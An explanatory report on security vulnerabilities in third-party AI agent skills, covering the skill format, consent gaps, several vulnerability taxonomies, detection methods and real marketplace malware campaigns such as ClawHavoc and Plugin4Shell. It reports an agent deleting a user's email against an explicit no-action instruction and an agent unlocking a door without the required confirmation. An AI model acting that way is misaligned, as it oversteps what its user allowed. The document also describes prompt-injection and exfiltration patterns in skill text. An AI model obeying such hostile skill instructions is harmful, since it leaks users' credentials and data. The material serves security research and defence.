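# Security Vulnerabilities in Third-Party Agent Skills and How They Are Detected

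## What is an agent skill, and how does an agent run one?

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an AI agent loads when it does a particular kind of task. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it open files, run commands and use web services. It can work through many steps without a person directing each one. There are skills for filling in PDF forms, deploying websites, trading cryptocurrency and unlocking front doors. Anyone can write and publish a skill, so people often install skills written by strangers.

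Much of the security problem with third-party skills is familiar from decades of installing strangers' software. Skills differ in that the agent also acts on a stranger's prose, using its user's access to files, accounts and the network. A *malicious skill* is one whose author intends harm. A *vulnerable skill* has a weakness that could cause or permit harm, whatever its author intended.

### What the folder contains

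The only file a skill requires is SKILL.md. The example below is a simplified adaptation of the PDF skill in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), a post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

```
fill-pdf-form/
├── SKILL.md
├── forms.md
└── scripts/
    └── list_fields.py
```

SKILL.md itself might read:

```
---
name: fill-pdf-form
description: Completes PDF forms. Use when the user has a form to fill in.
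---
1. Run scripts/list_fields.py on the user's file to find the blank fields.
2. Check forms.md for how to write dates, names and tick-boxes.
3. Fill in what the user has told you. Ask about anything missing.
4. Save the result as a new file. Never overwrite the original.
```

The lines between the two rows of dashes are metadata. Agent Skills' *Specification*, the official definition of the format, requires only two fields: a name of at most 64 characters, and a description of what the skill does and when to use it, in at most 1,024 characters. Skill authors can add a licence, a note on the software the skill needs, and an experimental field called `allowed-tools`. Everything after the second row of dashes is prose, with no rules about its form.

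In this example, the prose points to a script and a reference file. Its last line is a *guardrail*, a safety rule written in the skill's instructions. Nothing in the folder enforces this rule, but it works if the model follows it.

### How an agent loads it

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and a user may have dozens of skills. Agents therefore load skills in stages, a design called progressive disclosure.

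When a session starts, the agent's software puts the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the user's first message. Each entry takes up about 100 tokens (word fragments). Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, limits the whole list to roughly 2% of the context window and shortens the descriptions if the list is too long, according to OpenAI's *Agent Skills*.

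Suppose the user now asks for help with a tax form. The model compares the request with the descriptions and picks the PDF skill. Most products leave this choice to the model and do no keyword matching, according to Agent Skills' *Adding skills support*, a guide for developers. The full text of SKILL.md, which the specification recommends keeping under 5,000 tokens, then enters the conversation. The skill's author writes the description and so has a good deal of influence over when the skill is chosen.

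The agent uses the skill's other files last. The model opens `forms.md` when it reaches the second instruction, and it can run `list_fields.py` without reading it. Only the script's output goes back to the model. Anthropic presents this as an advantage, because code is more efficient and predictable than a model for jobs such as sorting a list. But *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the agent also gets a result without seeing what produced it. If `list_fields.py` also sent a copy of the tax form somewhere else, the conversation would not necessarily show it.

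What a skill's script can access, and therefore what the skill can do, depends on the product running it. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a script runs by default with the user's privileges, so it can open anything the user can. Claude Code now also offers optional file and network isolation. When a developer uses the same skill through Anthropic's Claude API, it runs in an isolated environment.

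### From plug-ins to a million skills

Li and colleagues count skills as the third major attempt to extend what language models can do. ChatGPT plug-ins (2023–2024) were the most tightly controlled of the three. Developers listed each plug-in's operations in a typed manifest and ran the code on their own servers, and OpenAI reviewed each plug-in before publication. Few people built or used them, and OpenAI shut the system down in April 2024.

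The Model Context Protocol (MCP) followed in November 2024. It gives AI applications and tool servers a standard way to communicate. Without a shared standard, connecting M applications to N tools could take M × N separate integrations. MCP servers can run on the user's own machine and need no review before release, but they still offer named operations with defined parameters.

Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025. They replaced the typed interface with a page of prose, which removed most of the remaining difficulty of writing one. Anthropic made the format an open standard on 18 December 2025 and later handed it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation. OpenAI added skills to Codex that same December (TechBriefly, *OpenAI launches Skills in Codex*, 2025). By April 2026, Agent Skills' *Client Showcase* listed 33 compatible products, including Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini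 CLI. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, is not on that list, but it also runs skills and has its own marketplace, ClawHub.

A marketplace here means any public site or registry from which people install skills. These have grown very quickly:

- In December 2025, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, collected 42,447 skills from two of them, skills.rest and skillsmp.com.
- ClawHub had 13,729 skills on 28 February 2026, by the count of VoltAgent, which maintains a curated list of them. Less than four weeks earlier, a scan of the whole registry had covered fewer than 4,000.
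- skills.sh, which the web-hosting company Vercel launched on 20 January 2026 according to Vaughan (2026), in *The Codex CLI Skills Ecosystem*, had passed a million by August. That figure comes from Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, who also ran the ClawHub scan.

The ClawHub figure is probably well out of date, and all of these totals overstate the number of distinct, working skills. In the December crawl, 7,353 entries (17.3%) led to code repositories that no longer existed. After Liu and colleagues removed these, along with duplicates, near-empty files and non-English skills, 31,132 were left. Use is also uneven. Vaughan notes that a few of the top skills on skills.sh passed 100,000 installs within weeks of its launch.

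Skills are easier to place next to older kinds of add-on. Liu and colleagues compare them with browser extensions, with MCP servers and with packages from npm, the public registry of JavaScript code, among others:

| | Browser extensions | npm packages | MCP servers | Agent skills |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Code execution | Sandboxed | Full | Full | Full |
| Vetting | Moderate | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
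| Autonomy | None | None | Varies | High |

A skill resembles an npm package in the first two rows, which is a reason for concern because researchers have found hundreds of malicious packages in npm and its Python counterpart. They differ in the last row because a program calls an npm package's code, whereas a skill guides an agent that chooses its own next step.

The ratings are coarse, though. The "full" execution rating applies only where the product doesn't isolate the script, and the "minimal" vetting rating describes late 2025. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, ClawHub added two screening systems, VirusTotal and ClawScan, after researchers reported malicious campaigns in February 2026. Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that the screening had not blocked between February and May.

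### Two programs in one package

`list_fields.py` is a computer program written in a language with exact rules, and engineers have spent decades building tools to analyse such languages. The numbered instructions in SKILL.md are in effect a program too, but one that a model carries out. They have no formal grammar, and what the model does with them depends on which model it is and what else is in the conversation.

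Either half can do harm alone. A sentence that tells the agent to send completed forms to a stranger is as damaging as a script that sends them, and it contains no code for a code scanner to find. The prose can also direct the agent to run a script, and the script's output returns to the model as text, which the model may treat as a further instruction.

The skill author's instructions, the contents of the tax form and the output of the script all reach the model as text in one context. This leaves room for *prompt injection*, in which an agent follows instructions in text it was supposed to treat as data. Database programmers largely solved a related problem with parameterized queries, which send the command and the user's values separately so that a value cannot be run as part of the command. Li and colleagues observe that skills have no equivalent way to separate instructions from data.

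A developer can try telling the model to ignore any instructions in a web page or an email. That doesn't work for SKILL.md, because a skill is only useful if the model follows its instructions.

### What the user approves

Someone who installs the PDF skill agrees to something like "this fills in forms", but the skill usually gets much broader access. Security researchers call this mismatch the *consent gap*.

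Li and colleagues define the gap using two sets. The set 𝒜 contains all the actions available to the agent on that machine, such as file operations, network calls and running other programs. The set 𝒟 contains the actions the skill declares in its description and optional fields. The gap is everything in 𝒜 that is not in 𝒟, because the user approves 𝒟 but the skill gets 𝒜. In the example, 𝒟 consists of reading one PDF and writing another, while 𝒜 may include reading saved passwords and uploading them.

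Time widens the gap. On their account one approval holds for all later sessions, and it attaches to the skill's identity instead of to a particular version of its text. An author who rewrites SKILL.md next month inherits the consent that users gave to the old one. (Claude Code picks up edits to an installed skill's SKILL.md even during a running session.)

Despite its name, the `allowed-tools` field does little to restrict which tools an agent can use. The specification does not require products to enforce it. In Claude Code, the field lets the agent use the listed tools without asking during the turn that invokes the skill, and every other tool stays available under the user's normal permission settings. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, which documents this behavior, warns that a skill can use the field to grant itself broad access.

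But Li and colleagues' account is somewhat too stark for some products. Claude Code's normal permission settings can still make it ask before using an unlisted tool. According to Gemini CLI's *Managing Agent Skills*, Gemini CLI asks the user to confirm the source of a skill installed from a remote address, and asks again whenever a skill is triggered. The second prompt shows the skill's name, its purpose and the folder it will be able to read, according to Gemini CLI's *Agent Skills*.

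Such prompts only partly close the gap between what users think a skill does and what it actually does. Someone who agrees to run `list_fields.py` may know only the file's name, not what the file does. People also tire of prompts and click through them. In December 2025, researchers demonstrated a skill that offered to make GIFs but ran ransomware.

Some skills don't need to be installed. A code repository can contain its own skills, which an agent may load when a developer starts work in that folder. The guide for developers suggests loading them only after the user has marked the folder as trusted, but products don't have to follow this advice.

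Anthropic advises users to install skills from trusted sources and to read the files of any others carefully first. Reading the files is sensible for one skill but impractical for a million. Even a careful reader cannot foresee everything an agent will do with a skill's text, because its behavior can vary with the user's request.

### Terms from software testing

Automated checks borrow most of their methods from software testing, and the PDF skill is enough to illustrate the vocabulary.

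*Static analysis* examines a skill's text and code without running them, for instance by searching `list_fields.py` for commands that open a network connection. *Taint analysis* tracks whether data from an untrusted or sensitive place, called the *source*, reaches an operation where it could do harm, called the *sink*. Here the source is the user's tax form, and a sink could be an upload.

*Fuzzing* means running a system on many generated inputs, usually guided by the results so far, to provoke a failure. A fuzzer might send hundreds of differently worded form-filling requests to an agent that has the skill installed. It then needs an *oracle*, a rule for deciding whether a run has failed. An oracle for "never overwrite the original" is easy to write because it only has to compare the file before and after the run. Other guardrails are harder to turn into a rule. *No Attack Required* (Li,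 Wen and colleagues, 2026) discusses a smart-home skill that tells the agent to confirm with the user before unlocking a door, and an oracle for that has to define what counts as confirmation. These tests belong in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where researchers can run a skill and watch it without causing real damage.

A detector's *precision* is the share of flagged skills that are bad, and its *recall* is the share of bad skills that it flags. If 50 out of 1,000 skills are bad and a detector flags 80 skills, 40 of them bad, its precision is 50% and its recall is 80%. A detector that flagged all 1,000 would have 100% recall but only 5% precision, so judging a detector requires both measures.

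## What kinds of vulnerability do skills have?

Suppose the form-filling skill leaks its user's tax return. The author may have planned this from the start. Someone may have taken over the author's account and added a line to a skill that people already trusted. Or the author may simply have been careless, for instance by sending error reports, with the form's contents inside, to a server that anyone can read. These are the three kinds of adversary in Liu and colleagues' threat model: malicious authors, supply-chain attackers and negligent developers. (A *supply-chain attack* reaches its victims through a component they install and trust.)

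Harm can also occur without any of them. In *No Attack Required*, Li and colleagues describe an agent that uses a smart-home skill to unlock the front door when its user asks, but skips the confirmation that the skill requires. This is a *specification violation*, in which an ordinary request leads the agent to break one of the skill's own guardrails.

The remedy for a vulnerability depends on its cause. A marketplace can ban a malicious author, but a negligent author needs a bug report, and the owner of a stolen account needs it back. Liu and colleagues nevertheless call everything they find a "vulnerability", including malware, because their detector cannot reliably distinguish malice from carelessness.

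### Fourteen patterns

Their taxonomy is the most detailed account of what can be wrong inside a skill's folder. They took its four broad categories from existing security catalogues before looking at any skills, then identified 14 patterns by reading a sample of 500 skills. "Exfiltration" means sending data out without permission.

| Category | Pattern | What the skill does | Severity |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
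| Prompt injection | Instruction override | Tells the agent to ignore the user's or the system's rules | High |
| | Hidden instructions | Conceals directions to the agent in comments or formatting | High |
| | Exfiltration commands | Tells the agent to send its context to an outsider, often in the name of logging or backup | High |
| | Behavior manipulation | Steers the agent's choices without an open override | Medium |
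| Data exfiltration | External transmission | Sends collected data to a fixed outside address | Medium |
| | Environment variable harvesting | Collects settings that often contain passwords and access codes for online services (API keys) | High |
| | File system enumeration | Searches folders for sensitive files, such as login keys | Medium |
| | Context leakage | Sends the agent's conversation to an outside service | High |
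| Privilege escalation | Excessive permissions | Requests more access than its stated job needs | Low |
| | Sudo/root execution | Runs commands with administrator rights for no clear reason | Medium |
| | Credential access | Reads login keys, tokens or password stores | High |
| Supply chain | Unpinned dependencies | Installs other people's packages without fixing the version | Low |
| | External script fetching | Downloads code and runs it during a task | High |
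| | Obfuscated code | Contains code that someone has made deliberately hard to read | High |

Some of these patterns differ mainly in whether the skill's written instructions or its scripts cause the harm. For example, exfiltration commands and context leakage can both send a private conversation to a stranger, but exfiltration commands are written instructions that the agent follows, while context leakage happens in a script.

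The "prompt injection" category uses the term more broadly than usual, since an agent is supposed to follow SKILL.md. A hostile instruction in that file is a problem because the user never knowingly agreed to it.

Liu and colleagues gave each pattern a fixed severity, and a skill takes the severity of its worst pattern. A High pattern strongly suggests malice or creates an immediate opening for an attack. A Medium pattern could come from either negligence or an attack, and a Low pattern usually comes from bad habits. Two researchers assigned the severities independently and disagreed about only one pattern, file system enumeration.

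Their agreement doesn't show that the tiers are a good guide to intent. When the team manually reviewed the 87 highest-risk skills in its survey, it found clear signs of malice in only 23. The other 64 behaved dangerously but might have been written without malice, like a backup tool that sends files to a misconfigured address.

The High patterns can also be ambiguous, some more than others. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for telling an agent to send data out and keep quiet about it, but ordinary software often reads credentials and downloads installers. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that flagged the official installation command for SDKMAN, a tool for programmers, because someone could compromise the download source. Even code that looks obfuscated may only be minified, which developers do to make it smaller.

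### Problems outside the folder

Liu and colleagues examined skills one at a time and assumed that the software running them was trustworthy. They therefore have no pattern for specification violations, which can occur even when the skill's text contains nothing wrong. They also excluded skills that are harmful only in combination, such as one that collects credentials and another that sends them elsewhere.

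Content that arrives after review is a larger gap. External script fetching covers downloaded code, but a skill can also tell its agent to consult a web page, and whoever controls the page can later add hostile instructions. A marketplace that rechecked the skill's own files would find them unchanged. *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, by Li and colleagues, cites a scan in which the security company Air Security found that 17,822 of 142,836 published skills refer to untrusted outside sources of instructions.

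The agent software itself can also have flaws. Check Point Research, a security company's research team, disclosed two in Claude Code in February 2026. The first let a malicious code repository run commands before the user saw a prompt about trusting it. The second let a repository's settings redirect the user's traffic, including authentication tokens, to an attacker. Later versions of Claude Code fixed both.

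An agent's file parser can also be vulnerable. It converts the metadata in SKILL.md from text into data the agent can use, and some parsers can run code during that conversion. A malicious skill could then run code as soon as the agent loads it, before the user has asked for anything. OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of web security risks, calls this unsafe deserialization in its *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026). Because the flaw is in the agent rather than in one skill, any skill the agent loads could exploit it, and one fix to the agent removes it for all of them.

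### Three other taxonomies

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* covers much of what is missing, with 19 scenarios in seven categories. The scenarios range from how a skill gains trust, to what it does when active, to what remains afterwards. Supply-chain compromise, prompt injection and data exfiltration are again among the categories. The other four are consent abuse, code execution, persistence and propagation between agents.

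Persistence matters most for anyone cleaning up after an attack. Many agents read a file of standing instructions at the start of every session. A malicious skill can add a line to this file, and the line stays there after the skill is deleted. Propagation, in which one compromised agent passes hostile instructions to others, is more speculative because Li and colleagues found no documented case involving skills. They grade the evidence for each of their 19 scenarios, and the seven real incidents and demonstrations they analyse cover 11 of them.

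They also record whether each problem comes from the skill format, a particular product or the way people distribute skills, which shows who could fix it. Anthropic could repair the Claude Code flaws on its own, but closing the consent gap would mean changing the format.

Still, every scenario in the scheme involves an attacker, and carelessness counts only when an attacker can exploit it. For example, a language model writing a skill may invent a package name, which an attacker can then register. The scheme doesn't cover guardrails that fail in ordinary use. Li and colleagues also misreport the earlier survey, calling injection its most common class of vulnerability when it was the rarest, at 0.7% of skills.

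*Agent Skill Security* (Badhe and Tiwari, 2026) groups attacks by the stage of a skill's life at which they begin: authoring, storage, retrieval, selection, execution or evolution (later updates). Each stage relies on an assumption that an attacker can break. Selection, for instance, relies on accurate descriptions, so an attacker can get a skill chosen by inventing ratings or falsely claiming that it processes everything locally. During storage, an attacker can replace a repaired skill with an older version that still has the flaw and a valid signature. Of the four taxonomies, only this one has a category for harmless skills that become unsafe when combined.

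Parts of Badhe and Tiwari's scheme fit an idealised system better than today's products. They give retrieval its own stage because they expect an agent to search a large repository and rank the results. An attacker can distort that ranking by stuffing a skill's description with keywords. But most products show the model every installed skill's description, so there is often no ranking to distort. A missing signature, another of their storage attacks, means little where nobody signs skills, and OWASP notes that ClawHub let people publish without signing anything. Badhe and Tiwari also assume that the agent's software works correctly, as Liu and colleagues do, and consider only deliberate attacks, as Li and colleagues do.

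OWASP wrote its list for people who have to manage these risks. It rates malicious skills and supply-chain compromise as critical. Four risks are high:

- over-privileged skills, which have more access than they need
- insecure metadata, such as a false brand name or an understated list of permissions
- unsafe deserialization
- weak isolation between the skill and the rest of the machine

The four medium risks are update drift (installed skills miss fixes or silently receive bad updates), poor scanning, no governance, and cross-platform reuse (a skill loses its safety settings when moved to another product). Several of these are weaknesses in the defences around a skill, so a company could have them even if every skill it installed were flawless. For example, it could have no record of who installed them.

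OWASP's list is less helpful for telling attacks apart. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) sorted its findings of malicious intent into the list's categories, and 240 of the 280 went into the single entry for malicious skills. The list also differs between versions. OWASP's project page is labelled 1.0 and dated March 2026, while the full document is version 0.5, from June. Pandey and colleagues note that the project's repository and its document have diverged. The version they used has an entry for untrusted external instructions, which is not among the ten in the June document.

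The table compares how the four taxonomies handle the problems on which they differ:

| | Liu and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Badhe and Tiwari | OWASP |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Careless developers | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Guardrails that fail in ordinary use | No | No | No | No |
| Harmless skills that do harm together | No | No | Yes | No |
| Instructions that change after review | Downloaded code only | Yes | Updates to the skill only | Depends on version |
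| Flaws in the agent's software | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Effects that outlast the skill | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Manipulated search or selection | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All four cover the core problems of hostile instructions, data theft, excessive access and compromised dependencies, although OWASP spreads prompt injection across several entries.

OWASP comes closest to covering the row with four noes. It describes an OpenClaw user who asked her agent to review her inbox without taking any action, but the agent deleted large amounts of email before she could stop it. OWASP uses the case to illustrate its entries on excessive privilege and missing governance. Tighter permissions would have limited the damage, but neither entry describes the original failure, which was that the agent disregarded a clear instruction.

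### Malicious or merely vulnerable?

Yang and colleagues classify skills by intent and harm. A skill designed to compromise its user is *malicious*, even if it would fail. A skill with legitimate intent is *risky* if its behavior could cause damage and *benign* otherwise. "Risky" is close to what most people mean by a vulnerable skill. If they cannot determine the intent, for instance because the skill contains unexplained hidden text, they call the skill *suspicious*.

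Experts apply the categories differently, even though the definitions are clear. Yang and colleagues rechecked 157 skills that a companion study to Liu and colleagues' survey had labeled malicious. They confirmed 95 as malicious, judged 34 benign and put the remaining 28 in the two middle groups. Liu and colleagues' annotators initially disagreed about 34 of 200 skills, mostly because the code could be either a legitimate function or an attack.

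Pandey and colleagues score a skill's malicious intent separately from its exposure, which is the amount of damage its access would allow. Powerful access is a reason for care, but it is a poor indicator of malicious intent, since four in five of the skills at their two highest exposure levels had no malicious or suspicious verdict.

Scanners can flag legitimate penetration-testing skills because these skills have to read credentials and hunt for sensitive files. Security staff use them to break into their own systems and find weaknesses. Liu and colleagues' scanner flagged 67.4% of the security skills in their categorised sample. The team then reviewed 60 of the flagged skills and found that 68.3% behaved like legitimate tools, while the rest had warning signs such as a deceptive description or hidden data exfiltration.

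Definitions of a malicious skill differ in whose harm they count. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) calls a skill malicious if it would harm the person installing it, that person's environment or the agent's intended operation. It treats attack tools separately unless they harm their own user. Pandey and colleagues count published attack tools as threats, and these tools make up about a third of the listings in which they found any sign of a threat. A legitimate testing tool could therefore be a threat by their definition but not malicious by the other. The narrower definition seems better for someone deciding whether to install a skill. As Pandey and colleagues say, whether a marketplace should host attack tools is a question of policy.

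Skills that legitimately need credentials are easier to judge if the reviewer can see where the credentials go. Yang and colleagues describe clawcall, a skill that makes phone calls for its user. A detector blocked it for sending an API key to the ClawCall service, but that service had issued the key, so this was an ordinary login. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a collection of malicious skills for testing detectors, describes how attackers can disguise credential access as authentication setup.

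OWASP gives the example of a weather assistant that reads a file containing all of its user's API keys. A weather skill that read only its own key and sent it to the weather service would be benign. One that read the whole file but still sent only its own key would be vulnerable, since a bug or a prompt injection could expose the other keys. One that sent the other keys to its author would be malicious. All three read a credential, so a rule that checks only for credential access cannot distinguish them.

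An unpinned dependency is the hardest case in which to judge intent, because even the destination doesn't indicate it. A dependency is a package of someone else's code that the skill needs, and pinning it means naming an exact version. Without pinning, the skill may install whatever version is newest that day. Liu and colleagues rate this Low and attribute it to negligence, which is usually fair. In Pandey and colleagues' sample, 99% of the skills that declared dependencies had at least one unpinned, so finding one is almost no evidence of an author's motives.

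But a patient attacker could write the same line. In what Li and colleagues call a deferred dependency attack, no malicious code exists when reviewers check the skill, and the attacker publishes a malicious version of the package later. The Low rating reflects the usual cause of the problem and is a poor guide to how bad the result could be.

By the ordinary definitions, a skill with an unpinned dependency is vulnerable as soon as it is published, but it is malicious only if its author plans to swap in a malicious version of that dependency. If a stranger hijacks the package, the skill starts delivering an attack even though its author is innocent and its own files haven't changed.

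## Which attacks and flaws have been found in real marketplaces?

The earliest malicious skill that the Chinese antivirus company Antiy found on ClawHub dates from 27 January 2026. It posed as a trading bot for Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. According to Antiy's *ClawHavoc*, a mass upload began on 31 January, when seven accounts posted 386 malicious skills, and one of those accounts posted 354 of them.

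Koi, which sells tools for controlling what software employees install, disclosed the campaign the next day and named it ClawHavoc. Its researcher Oren Yomtov had audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub with help from his own OpenClaw agent, and had checked every finding himself. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) lists 341 malicious skills and attributes 335 of them to one campaign.

Many of these skills targeted cryptocurrency owners. Koi counted 111 crypto tools, such as wallet trackers, along with 57 YouTube utilities and 29 skills whose names resembled that of ClawHub's own command-line tool. The attackers wrote professional-looking documentation that told users to first install a helper program, which was malware. On Macs it was Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent out for $500 to $1,000 a month. It collects browser passwords, login keys, chat logs and cryptocurrency wallets.

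Most of the skills therefore did no damage until someone followed the setup instructions. Antiy describes the method as deceiving the user through a document rather than exploiting a software flaw. Trend Micro, another security company, found the same malware on both ClawHub and the marketplace SkillsMP. It notes that the agent can make the deception more convincing by passing on the fake requirement to a user who trusts the agent.

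The other six skills in Koi's audit worked differently. Two were functional Polymarket search tools with a hidden command that gave the attacker control of the computer when the user ran a search. Three asked for a fake login tool to be installed. The last, a weather skill called rankaj, copied the file where OpenClaw keeps its user's API keys and sent it to an outside address, without having to persuade the user to do anything.

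Nobody has published a reliable number of victims. Skills from the busiest account had nearly 7,000 downloads, according to Paubox's *Malicious crypto skills compromise OpenClaw AI assistant users*. Antiy counted 14,285 downloads of another account's 60 packages. A variant of the fake ClawHub tool had nearly 100 installations when the security company Snyk wrote about it in *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign*. None of these figures counts infections, since a person could download a skill and never install the helper program. Download counts may not reflect real interest either. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* demonstrated a flaw in ClawHub's download ranking that let an attacker push any skill to first place.

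Before the campaign, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish on ClawHub. OpenClaw's developers acknowledged that they could not review so many submissions in time, according to *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware*, a notice from ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team. By 3 February the project had removed skills by hand and published a security advisory. Its founder, Peter Steinberger, added a way to report skills, and ClawHub now automatically hides any skill that three different users report.

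Antiy considered the reporting rule necessary but far from sufficient. It found the 60 packages mentioned above still available on 5 February. The rule also depends on users noticing a problem, and three accounts working together could presumably use it to hide a harmless skill. ClawHub later added automated screening, which doesn't require a user report.

### Why the ClawHavoc counts differ

Published totals for the campaign run from a couple of hundred to more than a thousand:

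| Count | Source | Date in 2026 | What it covers |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Over 200 | ThaiCERT | 4 February | Skills distributing password stealers |
| 341 | Koi | 1 February | Malicious skills among the 2,857 then on ClawHub |
| 386 | Paubox | Early February | Malicious skills that all used one attacker's server |
| 824 | Koi | 16 February | All malicious skills found so far, in a marketplace of over 10,700 |
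| 1,184 | Antiy | 5 February | Malicious packages in ClawHub's whole history |

Koi's first figure comes from a single audit made while attackers were still uploading skills. OpenSourceMalware, which reported the same campaign independently in *ClawdBot skills ganked your crypto* (2026), updated its report on 2 and 3 February because the number of skills kept growing. Koi's second figure covers later uploads, including fake security scanners, but an audit of a live marketplace can miss skills that are uploaded and removed between scans. Antiy searched ClawHub's historical repository, so its total includes packages that ClawHub had already taken down. Antiy also counts packages, while Koi counts skills, so the totals would differ more if one skill had several packages.

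Most of the 1,184 malicious packages were no longer among the 3,498 skills left on ClawHub after its first clean-up, so dividing the first number by the second would not give a meaningful infection rate.

The totals are also a poor guide to the number of attackers. Antiy traced its 1,184 packages to 12 accounts, two of which uploaded 1,067. A publisher who generates hundreds of near-identical skills can greatly raise the count without reaching many more people.

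### ClawHub after screening

The five malicious skills that Unit 42 found between February and May 2026 were more varied. Two were presented as tools for using TradingView, a charting service for traders, on a Mac. They used the same kind of fake setup step as ClawHavoc to deliver a different password stealer. Their publisher uploaded them on 17 May, more than three months after Koi's disclosure.

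A third skill, omnicogg, claimed to connect an agent to services such as Reddit, Steam and Spotify, but delivered Atomic Stealer from a server that the ClawHavoc attackers had used. JFrog, another security company, had publicly identified omnicogg as malicious in March, but people could still download it in mid-May. Part of the failure was therefore in follow-up, since ClawHub could have acted on JFrog's warning without a better scanner.

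The remaining two made money through the agent's ordinary work, without installing malware. One, money-radar, advised users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges. Before answering a financial question, the agent had to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website. It then had to recommend products from the list through links that could earn the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the advice at any time by editing this list, without changing the skill.

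The other skill, letssendit, had agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet to launch a new joke token. The operator would buy the token at the lowest price before allocating any to the agents. The token then went on public sale, where outside buyers could mistake the agents' coordinated activity for real demand. Unit 42 calls this a pump-and-dump scheme, but gives no figures for money lost or for how many people installed any of the five skills.

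OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned their publishers' accounts after Unit 42 reported the skills. On 1 June, ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would help screen its skills. Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells products meant to counter these threats, now including Koi's.

### Official-looking names

In June 2026 the security company Manifold Security reported 23 packages on ClawHub that had names beginning with @openclaw or @clawhub, such as @openclaw/security-gate, but belonged to unrelated accounts. These were plugins (add-ons that run their own code), not agent skills in the strict sense. Underhill (2026), in *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks*, notes that users could easily have mistaken them for official software.

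An owner's name at the start of a plugin's name is supposed to identify the publisher. On npm, only verified members of an organisation can publish under its name, and the registry enforces this automatically. ClawHub's publishing guidelines had the same rule, but ClawHub did not apply it consistently, according to HEAL Security. Of the 1,508 plugins in the catalogue, 557 had names that began with an owner's name, but not all of those owners had been verified. The 23 plugins with misleading names came from 15 accounts, which makes a single coordinated campaign less likely, though some accounts held several.

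VPNCentral's *23 ClawHub Plugins Used Official-Looking Scopes to Impersonate Trusted OpenClaw Tools* reports that Manifold found no outright malicious code in the plugins. However, an owner could add some in a later update, after people had installed the plugin because they trusted its name. This was a weakness in the marketplace with no known victims. By 19 June, ClawHub had unlisted all 23 plugins and created a formal process for disputing a name.

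Around the same time, a research demonstration produced a much larger number. AIR, which sells security products for agent add-ons, built a malicious skill and promoted it until, by its own account, it controlled more than 26,000 agents. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* gives the figure only as reported. The demonstration is evidence that many people will install a stranger's skill, but it was not a criminal attack.

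### Copies that turned malicious later

Criminals have also distributed fake skills outside the marketplaces' upload systems. *AgentBaiting* (Island, July 2026) described FakeGit, an operation with about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories. More than 800 of them posed as skills or MCP servers, and public registries and catalogues listed these more than 600 times. The malware was called SmartLoader. Island, which sells a browser to businesses, also reports more than 14 million downloads, but that figure covers the whole operation, most of which did not involve skills.

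In a campaign on skills.sh, attackers cloned real skills under slightly altered names and left them harmless while downloads accumulated. They then added code that stole users' credentials. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, presented the case at the Black Hat security conference on 6 August 2026. It had found dozens of malicious skills in public registries, and it announced them alongside the launch of AI Total, its free service for testing skills.

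One family of these clones had more than 1.7 million installs. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* reports Zenity's warning that this figure counts downloads, not unique victims. One person who installs a skill on three machines can add three to the total. Some of the downloads must also date from before the skills were altered, and those users were at risk only if they later received the altered version. The number of people who lost credentials could be far below 1.7 million and cannot be estimated from the download figure.

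Approval of a skill carries over to its later versions, so even someone who read every file on the day of installation would have had no warning.

Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the malicious skills. Taking down a listing prevents new installations from it but leaves existing copies in place, and TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that manual removal was still necessary.

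### Plugin4Shell

Marketplaces can pin a plugin to the version their reviewers approved, and the agent is then supposed to install only that version. On 17 September 2026, AIR disclosed a flaw in how four coding agents handled this step: Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot. It named the flaw Plugin4Shell.

Each agent requested the approved version of a plugin but did not check that it received that version. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could therefore supply malicious code while the plugin still appeared to be pinned to the approved version. That code would run with the user's access and, if automatic updates were on, without the user clicking anything.

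The flaw was in the agents' installers, so even a plugin that had passed a thorough review could become dangerous. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* argues that a marketplace could reduce the risk but not remove it, and that only an update to each agent could restore the missing check. The position on 21 September, according to Sakis (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, was as follows:

| Agent | Status |
| :- | :- |
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179 |
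| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix available |
| Gemini CLI | Discontinued, with no fix to come |

The "millions of agents" in AIR's headline are those that had the flaw, not those attacked through it. To exploit the flaw, an attacker would also have needed control of a plugin the victim already had. That is a real obstacle, but attackers do take over other people's repositories.

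AIR calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem. That seems doubtful, because Manifold had reported ClawHub's unenforced naming rule three months earlier, and that was also a weakness in how add-ons reach users. AIR also writes that businesses using its own marketplace and filter were not affected, which may be true but is a sales claim.

### TrojanPony

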